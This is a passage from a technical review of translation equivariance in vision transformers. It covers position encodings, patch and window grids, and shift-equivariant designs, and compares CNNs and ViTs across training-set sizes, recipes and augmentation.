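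In the example, let the encoding be $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The original signal becomes $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, and the attention output is $(1.90, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50)$. The signal shifted by one place becomes $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and its output is $(0.73, 0.73, 0.50, 0.50)$. No shift turns one output into the other. *Translution* points out that absolute position becomes part of each token's features, so in practice a transformer may struggle to recognise an object that has moved.

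Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, tested how strongly trained features depend on these encodings by training ViTs with and without them from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes. At test time, Mannes shuffled the tokens but left the encodings in place, and measured whether tokens at nearby positions still had similar features. Without encodings, this correlation fell to almost zero in every layer. That follows from the proof, because reordering the tokens only reorders the features. With encodings, much of the correlation reappeared, so position was shaping the features regardless of what the patches contained.

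A relative encoding depends only on the offset between two tokens. One common version adds a learned bias to each score:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V, \qquad B_{ij} = b_{i-j}.$$

A cyclic shift turns the scores $S$ into $TST^\top$ but leaves the position bias $B$ unchanged. The layer is equivariant if $TBT^\top = B$, or equivalently $TB = BT$. As the first section showed, this holds for every shift exactly when $B$ is circulant, meaning that its entries depend only on $i-j$ with wrap-around. The same condition forces a linear layer to be a convolution.

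A cyclic shift can change the bias between two tokens when one of them wraps around. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) notes that the usual table of biases for $M$ tokens has $2M - 1$ separate entries, for offsets from $-(M-1)$ to $M-1$. With four tokens, a query at position 4 and a key at position 3 have offset 1. After a cyclic shift by one place, they are at positions 1 and 4, with offset −3 and a different bias. Taking the offset modulo $M$ gives 1 in both cases and needs only $M$ entries.

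This explains why Ding and colleagues seem to disagree with Michaeli and Soudry. The former list relative biases among the parts of a ViT that break shift equivariance, while the latter describe relative schemes as preserving it at the level of tokens. The offset between two tokens doesn't change away from the edges, so both descriptions are right, but about different shifts.

A bias of this kind also removes the unwanted symmetry. Suppose it is so strong that every token copies its left-hand neighbour. The layer still commutes with shifts. For example, it maps $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and shifting the signal one place to the right first shifts the output too, giving $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. But the layer doesn't commute with swapping the second and third tokens. Swapping them in the signal gives $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which the layer maps to $(0, 1, 0, 1)$, whereas swapping them in the original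 output leaves it as $(0, 1, 1, 0)$.

Relative encodings without wrap-around can still reveal absolute position, much as zero padding does in a CNN, because a token at the left edge has nothing to its left. Rotary encodings, which many recent transformers use, rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on the offset between them. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer to output each token's coordinates from a fixed random input. It succeeded with both rotary and absolute encodings. Mannes's rotary models also had features tied to position. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspect that the cause is the slowest rotations, which vary gradually across the whole image.

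### Building a convolution from attention heads

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi proved in a paper presented in 2020 that attention with relative encodings can compute any convolution. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) states the result for a layer with $N_h$ heads and relative encodings of at least three dimensions. Such a layer can express any convolution with a $\sqrt{N_h} \times \sqrt{N_h}$ filter, as long as the heads are wide enough for the convolution's output channels. For example, a 3×3 filter requires nine heads.

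The construction assigns one offset to each head. Let $\delta$ be the offset from the query to a key, and let $\Delta_h$ be the offset assigned to head $h$. The head's score is

$$-\alpha\,\lVert \delta - \Delta_h \rVert^2 = -\alpha\left(\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\,\Delta_h \cdot \delta\right) - \alpha \lVert\Delta_h\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every key, so softmax cancels it. The rest is a weighted sum of three numbers, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and the two coordinates of $\delta$, which is why three dimensions are enough. When $\alpha$ is large, nearly all the weight falls on the one token at offset $\Delta_h$. With $\alpha = 10$, each position next to it receives less than 0.005% as much. Each head therefore copies one neighbour, and its value and output matrices multiply that neighbour by the filter weights for its offset. Adding up the heads gives

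$$y_i = \sum_h W_h\, x_{i + \Delta_h},$$

which is a convolution.

*Evolution* (2023) notes that this construction sets the query and key matrices to zero, so its attention scores don't depend on the image's content.

The theorem concerns what the layer can represent, which, as with fully connected networks, does not determine what the layer learns. Ordinary training starts from random queries and keys, with no head devoted to a single offset. Designers can instead initialize the layer to act like a convolution, as *ConViT* (2021) does.

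### The patch grid and attention windows

Even with a perfect relative position encoding, translation equivariance holds only for shifts by a whole number of patches. Multiplying each patch by the same matrix is equivalent to a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. With 16-pixel patches, a shift moves tokens without changing their contents only if it is a multiple of 16 pixels in both directions, which is true of one in 256 whole-pixel shifts.

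Other shifts move pixels across patch boundaries. For example, a row of eight pixels might be cut into two patches, $(0,0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,0,0)$. Shifting the row one pixel to the right changes the patches to $(0,0,0,0)$ and $(1,0,0,0)$. The bright pixel has moved from the end of one patch to the start of the next, where the embedding matrix multiplies it by different weights. The token for $(1,0,0,0)$ need not resemble either of the original tokens, so the shift does not simply reorder the tokens that attention receives.

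By this count, a ViT loses less equivariance than the ResNet-50 in the previous section, which is exactly equivariant to only one shift in 1,024. But the count doesn't measure how much the output changes for the remaining shifts, and the ResNet reaches its total stride gradually.

Some designs add a second grid to save computation. Attention scores every pair of tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 4-pixel patches, a 224×224 image has 3,136 tokens and about 9.8 million pairs. Swin, a widely used ViT, divides the tokens into a grid of local windows and computes attention only within each window. With windows of 7×7 tokens, that leaves 153,664 pairs.

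The windows are fixed, so a shift can separate tokens that were together. If four tokens $a, b, c, d$ form the windows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, a cyclic shift by one place produces $(d, a)$ and $(b, c)$. Token $a$ now exchanges information with $d$ instead of $b$. Only shifts by a whole number of windows avoid this. In the example with 4-pixel patches, windows are 28 pixels wide, so only one in 784 whole-pixel shifts preserves both the patch and window grids. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens in later layers, which adds further strides.

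### Grids that follow the image

Two groups adapted Chaman and Dokmanić's method for CNNs, which chooses the sampling grid from the signal, to transformers in 2023.

Ding and colleagues shift the image to fit the patch grid. With a patch width of 2, the row $(0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ has pixels $(0, 1, 0)$ in odd positions and $(3, 0, 0)$ in even positions. The even set has the larger norm, so the method shifts the row until those pixels start each patch, which gives the patches $(3, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the odd set has the larger norm, and the patches are $(0, 0)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. These are the same patches, moved by one token. The same procedure aligns attention windows. The networks also replace the position encoding with a small convolution that has wrap-around edges.

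Rojas-Gomez and colleagues instead compare all possible patch grids after the embedding step and keep the one with the highest shift-invariant score. They choose windows by the average norm of their tokens, use Chaman and Dokmanić's layer to merge tokens, and replace relative biases with the modulo version.

Both methods achieve almost perfect consistency under cyclic shifts. Ding and colleagues trained three networks on ImageNet with and without their changes:

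| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adaptive | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 75.5% | 76.4% | 86.6% | 100% |
| ViT-Base | 73.9% | 74.6% | 85.6% | 100% |
| Twins-Base | 80.6% | 80.6% | 91.3% | 100% |

The difference is larger when an adversary chooses the shift. Under the worst of 30 shifts of up to 15 pixels, the ordinary ViT-Small fell to 53.8%, while the adaptive version stayed at about 76%.

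Rojas-Gomez and colleagues modified Swin and three other ViTs that already contain windows, convolutions or merging steps. On ImageNet, consistency under cyclic shifts rose from 87–90% to at least 99.98%. For ordinary shifts, in which content leaves one edge and new content enters at the other, consistency rose by less than one percentage point. The modified versions processed up to 20% fewer images per second.

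### Attention for fractional shifts

A half-pixel shift changes the pixel values, so no patch grid recovers the same patches. Michaeli and Soudry's Alias-Free ViT handles these shifts by preventing aliasing, which required a different kind of attention.

If each of the $D$ columns of $X$ is treated as samples of a smooth signal, a fractional shift interpolates between tokens instead of reordering them, so the permutation proof no longer applies. The exponential in the softmax also causes aliasing, as other nonlinear steps do.

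Without the softmax, we can regroup the product $(QK^\top)V$ as $Q(K^\top V)$. Each entry of $K^\top V$ multiplies a column of keys by a column of values and sums over all positions. Shifting both columns by the same amount changes the phase of each frequency in both, and the two changes cancel in the product. The matrix $K^\top V$ is therefore invariant even to fractional shifts. Any function $f$ can then be applied to it safely, including a softmax, and the layer computes

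$$Q\, f(K^\top V).$$

The columns of $Q$ shift with the image, and the layer only mixes them with fixed coefficients, so its output shifts by the same amount.

Michaeli and Soudry used a variant of this layer from XCiT, an existing network. The layer's sum over positions ignores their order, so the layer cannot use spatial arrangement, but the small convolutions in every XCiT block can. The alias-free version has no positional encodings. Removing them from the ordinary small-scale XCiT raised its ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 70.7%.

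The network also changes the patch embedding, reducing the resolution in several smaller steps and filtering at each one, because a single low-pass filter strong enough for a stride of 16 would erase most fine detail. It changes layer normalisation as well, which ordinarily divides every token by its own factor and so distorts the signal across positions.

The larger of the two alias-free models scored 81.8% on ImageNet, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary XCiT and 81.3% for a version with an adaptive grid. Its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of images under random cyclic shifts of either whole or half pixels, compared with 91.4% (whole-pixel) and 89.8% (half-pixel) for the ordinary model. Training it took 487 hours on eight GPUs, up from 69 hours for the ordinary model, mainly because the filtering uses repeated Fourier transforms.

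### Removing position from trained features

Pawlowsky and colleagues changed the positional encoding of a network after training. They mainly studied DINOv2, a ViT with learned absolute encodings that was trained without labels on a large image collection. Many researchers reuse its features for other tasks.

The first test measured how much information about position those features contain. On 100 microscope images with no preferred direction, a linear function of the features explained 86% of the variance in the patches' coordinates. The figure was 97% for DINOv3, which has rotary encodings, and 7% for a ViT with learned encodings that was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The training task therefore matters as well as the type of encoding.

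They then replaced DINOv2's position encodings with ALiBi, which subtracts an amount proportional to the distance between two tokens from their attention score. They measured distance with wrap-around edges, so the bias satisfies the cyclic condition above. They trained the altered network to reproduce the original's features after setting the four most position-dependent channels of those features to zero. A linear function could no longer predict the coordinates from the new features.

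To check that the features remained useful, they trained a linear classifier to label every pixel of photographs from VOC12, a standard segmentation dataset. They also shifted test images cyclically, computed the features and shifted them back before classifying. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 1 as the maximum:

| Positional encoding | Original images | Cyclically shifted images |
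|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute (DINOv2) | 0.762 | 0.760 |
| None | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| ALiBi | 0.769 | 0.769 |

The two networks without absolute encodings each score the same in both columns. ALiBi does not correct for the patch grid, so theory predicts exact agreement only for shifts by whole patches. But the original DINOv2 lost just 0.002, so its absolute encodings did almost no harm here. Pawlowsky and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on enough labelled images learns to ignore the position information.

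The network without any positional encoding also did surprisingly well, even though it is symmetric under every reordering of the patches. It failed mainly where identical patches belong to different things, such as a white cat's shoulder and the white background behind it. ALiBi helps in those cases, but it needs 765 megabytes of memory instead of 240 for an image of 1,500 by 1,500 pixels.

### Stability under shifts and the need for data

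The three papers on shift-equivariant transformers report large gains in stability, but their main experiments do not vary the training set size within a single dataset. We therefore have to infer from less direct comparisons whether these designs need fewer training images.

The most encouraging one comes from Rojas-Gomez and colleagues, who trained the same networks on CIFAR and on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images. The table gives the change in accuracy on unshifted images from their adaptive design, in percentage points, for the versions with wrap-around edges:

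| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | +3.24 | +4.10 | +0.85 |
| SwinV2 | +2.56 | +2.95 | +0.96 |
| CvT | +3.81 | +9.58 | +0.04 |
| MViTv2 | +0.41 | +1.21 | +0.10 |

The gains are larger on the smaller datasets, as would be expected if the models needed less training data. But the experiments also differ in other ways. The CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and had to be enlarged to 224 or 256, training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300, and the ImageNet results come from a single run.

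Michaeli and Soudry's results suggest the opposite. They trained two sizes of XCiT from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. The alias-free version was less accurate than the ordinary one in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The adaptive grid clearly helped in only one of the six. After pretraining on ImageNet, the larger alias-free model was ahead on all three datasets, but by at most 0.4 points.

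A likely reason for the conflict is that Michaeli and Soudry's ordinary networks were already more accurate, reaching 97% to 98% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89% to 96% for those of Rojas-Gomez and colleagues. Michaeli and Soudry trained for 1,000 epochs, and XCiT's convolutions already provide some of the missing structure. In the table above, the strongest network on CIFAR also gained the least on CIFAR.

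Work on other symmetries has come closer to a direct test. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, built rotations and reflections into ViTs and trained them on reduced sets of aerial photographs. They report that the symmetry can improve accuracy for the same number of parameters, but call the results preliminary. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, claim better data efficiency for a similar design, but their main experiments do not vary the number of training images. On a 50,000-image subset of ImageNet, their version of Swin scored 87.08% against 87.06% for the original with half the parameters, which is a saving in model size rather than training data.

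The clearest saving in labels comes from the altered DINOv2. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a classifier to segment microscope images of nickel alloys from a few scribbled labels on five images, and tested it on 17 others. With one scribble per class on each training image, the overlap score was 0.57 with the ALiBi features and 0.29 with the original ones. With more labels, the best scores were 0.75 and 0.69 respectively. When labels are so few, the classifier could treat the location of a scribble as a property of the material. Position is irrelevant in these images, which makes them an unusually favourable case. The features also came from a network already trained on a huge collection of photographs, so the experiment shows that a small classifier can need fewer labels, but not how many images a transformer needs when trained from scratch.

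## How dataset size changes the comparison between convolutional networks and vision transformers

A standard vision transformer lacks locality and has little built-in shift symmetry, so the theory in earlier sections suggests it should need more training images than a CNN. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on datasets of different sizes. Its results are the main source of the common belief that CNNs are better for small datasets and transformers for large ones. In later experiments, the dataset size at which transformers caught up depended heavily on how they were trained.

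### The 2020 experiment

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained ViTs on three datasets of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned them (continued training) on ImageNet. The largest dataset, JFT-300M, is private to Google. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for two networks with 16-pixel patches:

| Pretraining dataset | Images | ViT-Base (86 million weights) | ViT-Large (307 million weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
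| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When pretrained only on ImageNet, the larger transformer was less accurate than the smaller one, and both were less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. With the two larger datasets, the transformers overtook the ResNets. After pretraining on JFT-300M, the best version of ViT-Large scored 87.8%, only slightly higher than a very large ResNet at 87.5%. The transformer's main advantage was needing much less computation, about 680 days on a single processor core compared with 9,900.

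To find more precisely the dataset size at which vision transformers overtake convolutional networks, Dosovitskiy et al. also pretrained both on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings for every subset size. They tested each network by fitting a linear classifier to its features using a few labelled ImageNet images per class. ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed when both were pretrained on 9 million images, but better when both were pretrained on 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same pattern.

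Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their results with hybrid networks, in which a ResNet processes the image before the transformer does, support this. The convolutions helped small models, but the longest-trained ViT-Large scored 87.12% on ImageNet with or without them.

### Better training recipes

The 2020 result for ImageNet depended on the training recipe, which includes the optimiser, the data augmentation and the methods that discourage memorisation. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, kept the ViT-Base architecture and the 1.3 million ImageNet images but changed the recipe. Their augmentation blended pairs of training images, pasted pieces of one image into another and applied random distortions. The new recipe raised accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1%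 at the same image resolution, a gain of 5.2 points. With the original recipe, a gain of 6.2 points had required over 200 times as many images.

The recipe was fragile. At a lower resolution, where the full recipe gave 81.8%, changing the augmentation reduced accuracy to between 75.8% and 81.2%. Replacing the optimiser, a variant of Adam, with ordinary stochastic gradient descent reduced it to 74.5%. In two other tests, removing a single regularisation method left the network below 5%, possibly because the remaining settings no longer suited it. A CNN of similar size, trained with the same data and augmentation, still did slightly better than the transformer, at 82.9%. (These figures exclude transformers that learned from a CNN teacher.)

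In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) found that a much simpler recipe was enough. They trained ViT-Small, which has 22 million weights, and augmented the images with RandAugment, which applies random distortions and colour changes, and Mixup, which blends pairs of images. They also used smaller batches, fixed position encodings and average pooling instead of a class token.

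| Recipe | 90 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Original with RandAugment and Mixup | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| All changes | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| All changes except RandAugment and Mixup | 73.6% | 73.7% |

The result after 90 epochs matches the classic ResNet-50 result. Training for longer hardly helped without the augmentation, but added 3.5 points with the full recipe. Augmentation can therefore make up for some of the data a transformer lacks, provided the transformer also trains for longer.

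In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained more than 50,000 ViTs under consistent conditions and found that well-chosen augmentation and regularisation improved accuracy about as much as using ten times as much training data. With them, ViT-Large scored 87.08% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, nearly matching the earlier 87.12% from JFT-300M. But reaching a given accuracy took about the same computation whether they used more data or better augmentation and regularisation. When they kept computation fixed on ImageNet-21k, augmentation and regularisation made all but the largest models worse.

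Larger transformers also stopped doing worse than smaller ones on ImageNet. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 82.2% accuracy for ViT-Base and 83.0% for ViT-Large after 300 epochs on ImageNet alone, compared with 78.7% and 74.0% under Steiner and colleagues' recipe. *ViT-5* (February 2026) reports 86.0% for a large transformer trained only on ImageNet, compared with 85.5% for the best earlier CNN it cites. These are each design's best results rather than a matched comparison, but they suggest that with current recipes, the dataset size at which transformers catch up with CNNs is no longer in the tens of millions of images and may be 1.3 million or fewer.

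### CNNs with billions of images

The belief that transformers do better on very large datasets also depended on which CNNs they were compared with. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used modified ResNets, whose basic design dates from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a CNN with newer design choices, and found it competitive with Swin and similar transformers.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretrained another family of CNNs, called NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They compared their best network with published transformers, estimating how much computation each would need on the same kind of chip:

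| Network | Type | Pretraining, in core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | CNN | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A small change to fine-tuning raised the CNN's accuracy to 90.4%. The best NFNet trained without extra data had scored 86.8%, so the CNN also benefited greatly from more images. The comparison isn't exact, because the transformers used a 3-billion-image version of the dataset and NFNets run especially well on this chip. On an older chip, the CNN would need 250,000 core hours, compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14. Smith and colleagues see no strong evidence that pretrained transformers beat pretrained CNNs in a fair comparison. Their result removes the evidence that convolution is a handicap when data is abundant, but it doesn't show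 that convolution helps.

### Training from scratch on small datasets

Plain transformers still do worse when trained from random weights on only tens of thousands of images. *A Case for Axis-Decoupled, Channel-Primary Vision Transformers without Auxiliary Modules* (2026) compares a plain ViT with Swin, CvT (a transformer that contains convolutions) and its own redesigned transformer, ADViT.

| Network | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
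|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21.7 million | 95.1% | 74.0% | 61.2% |
| Swin-T | 27.5 million | 93.6% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| CvT-13 | 20.1 million | 96.7% | 83.4% | 70.7% |
| ADViT-S | 16.8 million | 97.2% | 83.6% | 72.3% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class instead of 5,000. The gap between ViT-S and CvT-13 is 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on CIFAR-100. The number of images per class may therefore matter more than the total, although CIFAR-100 is also harder in other ways.

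Longer training can shrink the gap between transformers and CNNs. Touvron and colleagues trained networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images for up to 7,200 epochs, so that the networks processed about as many images as in ImageNet training. The transformer reached 97.5% and the CNN 98.0%. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, found that strong augmentation and 1,600 epochs of training made both a transformer and a network with neither convolution nor attention competitive with CNNs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

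Patch size also affects these comparisons. With 16-pixel patches, a 32×32 image has only four tokens. *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026) reduced the patches to 4 pixels, which gives 64 tokens and takes about 13 times as much computation. The plain transformer still performed worse than hybrids that contain convolutions.

The gap also appears in specialised images. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) trained networks from scratch to classify pictures of zebrafish embryos. A ConvNeXt with 89 million weights scored 89.2%, a ViT with 87 million scored 84.8%, and a smaller Swin scored 86.8%. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised a smaller ConvNeXt from 89.5% to 92.6%, a gain of 3.1 points compared with the 4.4-point gap between the large ConvNeXt and the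 ViT.

### With a few thousand labelled images

Someone with only a few thousand labelled images will usually do best to fine-tune a pretrained network. Steiner and colleagues trained ViTs from scratch on about 3,000 pet photographs, using many combinations of augmentation, regularisation and learning rate, for up to 300,000 epochs. None came near the accuracy of a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning was also more accurate on about 30,000 satellite images, even though these look unlike most of the photographs used for pretraining. Training from scratch came close only after an extensive search for good settings and about a hundred times as much computation.

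The choice between a CNN and a transformer matters much less once both have had good pretraining. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of network on 19 varied tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. After pretraining on JFT-300M, ViT-Large averaged 76.28% and a large ResNet averaged 76.29%. On a set of flower photographs with 2,040 training images, the two models scored 99.7% and 99.6%.

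How a vision transformer is pretrained can make a large difference. On the flowers dataset, the original ViT-Base scored 89.5% after pretraining on ImageNet and 99.4% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Touvron and colleagues' version reached 98.4% with ImageNet alone, close to the 98.8% of a strong CNN. A better pretraining recipe therefore closed most of the gap with the CNN on a small dataset that was not used in pretraining.

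Recent comparisons slightly favour CNNs, though they don't vary the amount of labelled data. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that a pretrained ConvNeXt consistently beat a ViT of similar size on adult chest X-rays, especially at high resolution. The advantage remained when fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. These X-ray datasets are large, so the result may not apply to datasets of a few thousand images. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) converted time series into images and classified them using features from pretrained networks. ConvNeXt features gave 82.1% and ViT features 81.6% when both networks were pretrained on images and captions by the same general method.

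The conventional view is therefore still useful when no suitable pretrained model exists. In that case, a CNN or a transformer with convolutions is the safer choice. For most small image collections, it makes sense to try both good pretrained CNNs and good pretrained vision transformers.

### What else differs between the networks

None of these comparisons measures how much translation equivariance contributes. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) attributes the CNN's advantage with limited data to locality and weight sharing, which is the usual explanation. But a ViT also shares its weights across tokens, and neither a typical ViT nor a ResNet-50 is exactly equivariant to most shifts. The two networks break the symmetry in different ways, so the comparison is not between a network with the symmetry and one without it.

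CNNs usually reduce the resolution of their feature maps in several stages, whereas a plain ViT keeps the same grid of tokens throughout. This hierarchy can help a network combine small features into larger ones. The optimiser is another confounder. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used Adam for all their pretraining, including the ResNets, which people usually train with stochastic gradient descent. Adam worked slightly better for these ResNets on average, so it probably didn't put them at a disadvantage. But a training recipe that suits one architecture can be poor for another. Touvron and colleagues' transformer lost 7 points when they changed its optimiser.

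Comparing position encodings comes closer to isolating the effect of translation equivariance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues evaluated a pretrained ViT-Base on ImageNet using five labelled images per class. Its accuracy was 64.2% with the usual absolute encodings, 64.0% with relative encodings and 61.4% with none. Relative encodings bring attention closer to translation equivariance, but they did not improve on absolute encodings. The test doesn't rule out a benefit when training from scratch, because the patch grid still broke the symmetry in every version and large-scale pretraining may already have supplied whatever relative encodings would have added.

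### Restricting attention to nearby patches

*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) provides a partial control by changing locality within a transformer. Park and Kim trained ViTs from scratch on CIFAR-100 with 4-pixel patches, which gives an 8×8 grid of tokens. In one version, each token could attend to the whole grid, and in others only to a 5×5 or 3×3 window around itself. These windows move with the token, as a convolutional filter does, so narrowing them makes the network more local without changing the patch grid or weight sharing.

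The 5×5 version had a lower test error than the global one and fitted the training images better. The 3×3 version had about the same test error as the 5×5. Some of the CNN's advantage on small datasets can therefore come from locality alone. This agrees better with Favero and colleagues' theory, in which small windows greatly reduce the data needed, than with Mori and Weber's, in which locality matters little.

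A hierarchical design, which reduces resolution in stages, seems to matter even more. On CIFAR-100, ViT-S had an error of 30.4%, an 18-layer ResNet had 22.0%, and PiT-Ti, a small hierarchical ViT, had 24.1%. Park and Kim attribute most of the improvement to the multi-stage design, not to convolution. The networks differ in size, so we can't calculate exactly how much each contributed from these errors alone. Reducing the resolution adds strides, which weaken exact shift equivariance, so most of the gain in this comparison came from a design that makes the network less equivariant.

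They also question whether memorising the training images is why transformers do badly on small datasets. When they trained a ViT on as little as 2% of the data, its error rose, but it also fit the training images less well. A network that was memorising should fit a smaller training set better. They argue instead that the transformer's training loss curves downward in many directions early in training, which makes it harder to optimise, and that larger datasets reduce this problem.

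Dosovitskiy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that ViTs overfit smaller datasets more than ResNets do. The difference probably comes from augmentation. Park and Kim used strong augmentation and measured the fit on the altered images, which are much harder to memorise, while Dosovitskiy and colleagues added no extra regularisation for their smaller subsets. Optimisation can't fully explain Park and Kim's results. ViT-S had a lower training loss than the 18-layer ResNet (2.17 compared with 2.31), but its test error was 8.4 points higher, which is what we would expect if the two models had different inductive biases.

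### Transformers with and without a spatial symmetry

A cleaner test of symmetry would compare two transformers that differ in little besides their built-in symmetry. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on a physics problem, using 400,000 simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The networks received the objects' surfaces at two successive moments and had to predict their positions at the next one.

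Moving, rotating or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct prediction in the same way. One transformer has this symmetry built in, because it represents positions and directions as geometric objects and combines them only with operations that respect the symmetry. The other is a standard transformer. Both use Adam, treat each small surface triangle as a token, restrict half of their attention heads to combining information within an object, and move each object as a rigid whole. Locality and the optimiser therefore can't explain the difference between them, although the networks also differ in width and in how they represent geometry.

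Brehmer and colleagues fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of different training examples by a factor of 100,000. At an average of about 5,470 tokens per example, the datasets ranged from roughly 370 examples to 37 million. The equivariant transformer did better at every size, and its advantage grew substantially as the dataset shrank. They found no simple formula that fitted this dependence well, so the advantage can't be expressed as a fixed number of examples saved.

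Augmentation, which applied new random symmetry transformations to the examples in every epoch, made the standard transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one when datasets were small and training lasted thousands of epochs. When there was so much data that each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer remained ahead.

That remaining advantage is about computation. In a separate experiment with practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues varied the training budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations and tried several model sizes at each budget. The equivariant transformer had the lower error at every budget, by a factor of about two. For a budget of $C$ operations, they fitted the best achievable errors as

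$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

At $C = 10^{18}$, these formulas give errors of about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the standard transformer and $0.8 \times 10^{-5}$ for the equivariant one. The standard transformer would need about 12 times as much computation to reach the same error as the equivariant one. The fitted ratio of their errors falls slightly with scale, from 2.3 to 1.8 across the tested range, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the true ratio could be constant.

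The compute saving may be smaller in practice, because these are theoretical counts of operations. Two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, and the equivariant network's software used the chips less efficiently. The largest compute budget was also about a million times smaller than those of the biggest language models in 2024.

The symmetry and the task differ from those in image recognition. The experiment combines translations with rotations and reflections in three dimensions, so it doesn't measure the effect of translation alone. The physical symmetry is exact, whereas a shifted photograph loses content at one edge and gains it at the other, and its label may depend on position. The networks also receive the coordinates of each surface directly, so they have no patch grid or pixel sampling to break the symmetry.

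## Data augmentation as a substitute for built-in symmetry

In Brehmer and colleagues' physics experiment, a standard transformer trained on randomly transformed scenes needed no more examples than an equivariant one. If the same holds for shifted images, an unconstrained network can get the benefit of shared weights from its training data alone. Theory supports this for some models, but only if training uses enough of the shifts and a shifted image is as likely as the original.

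### One feature at many positions

Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, compare weight sharing and augmentation in a mathematical model of training. Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers on a ring. The label depends on one hidden feature $w^*$, a random direction of length 1, and on its shifted copies. If $\Pi$ is a cyclic shift by $d/r$ places, the target is

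$$f^*(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\sum_{k=0}^{r-1} \sigma(\Pi^k w^* \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a known polynomial. Shifting the input by any multiple of $d/r$ places leaves the label unchanged. The number of shifts $r$ grows with $d$, but more slowly than $\sqrt d$.

Three learners try to find the feature:

- The tied network has one filter and applies it at all $r$ positions, as a convolution does.
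- The untied network has several filters with separate weights and no sharing.
- The augmented network is the same untied network, but for each example it averages the loss over all $r$ shifts of the input.

All three start from random weights and use each example for one step of gradient descent. Waber and colleagues count the examples needed before some filter reaches a fixed correlation with one of the shifted copies of $w^*$.

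The count depends on a number $p$, the lowest degree that appears when $\sigma$ is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (a standard family of polynomials that are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs). For $p \geq 3$, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$n_{\text{tied}} \sim d^{\,p-1}, \qquad n_{\text{augmented}} \sim d^{\,p-1}, \qquad n_{\text{untied}} \sim r\,d^{\,p-1}.$$

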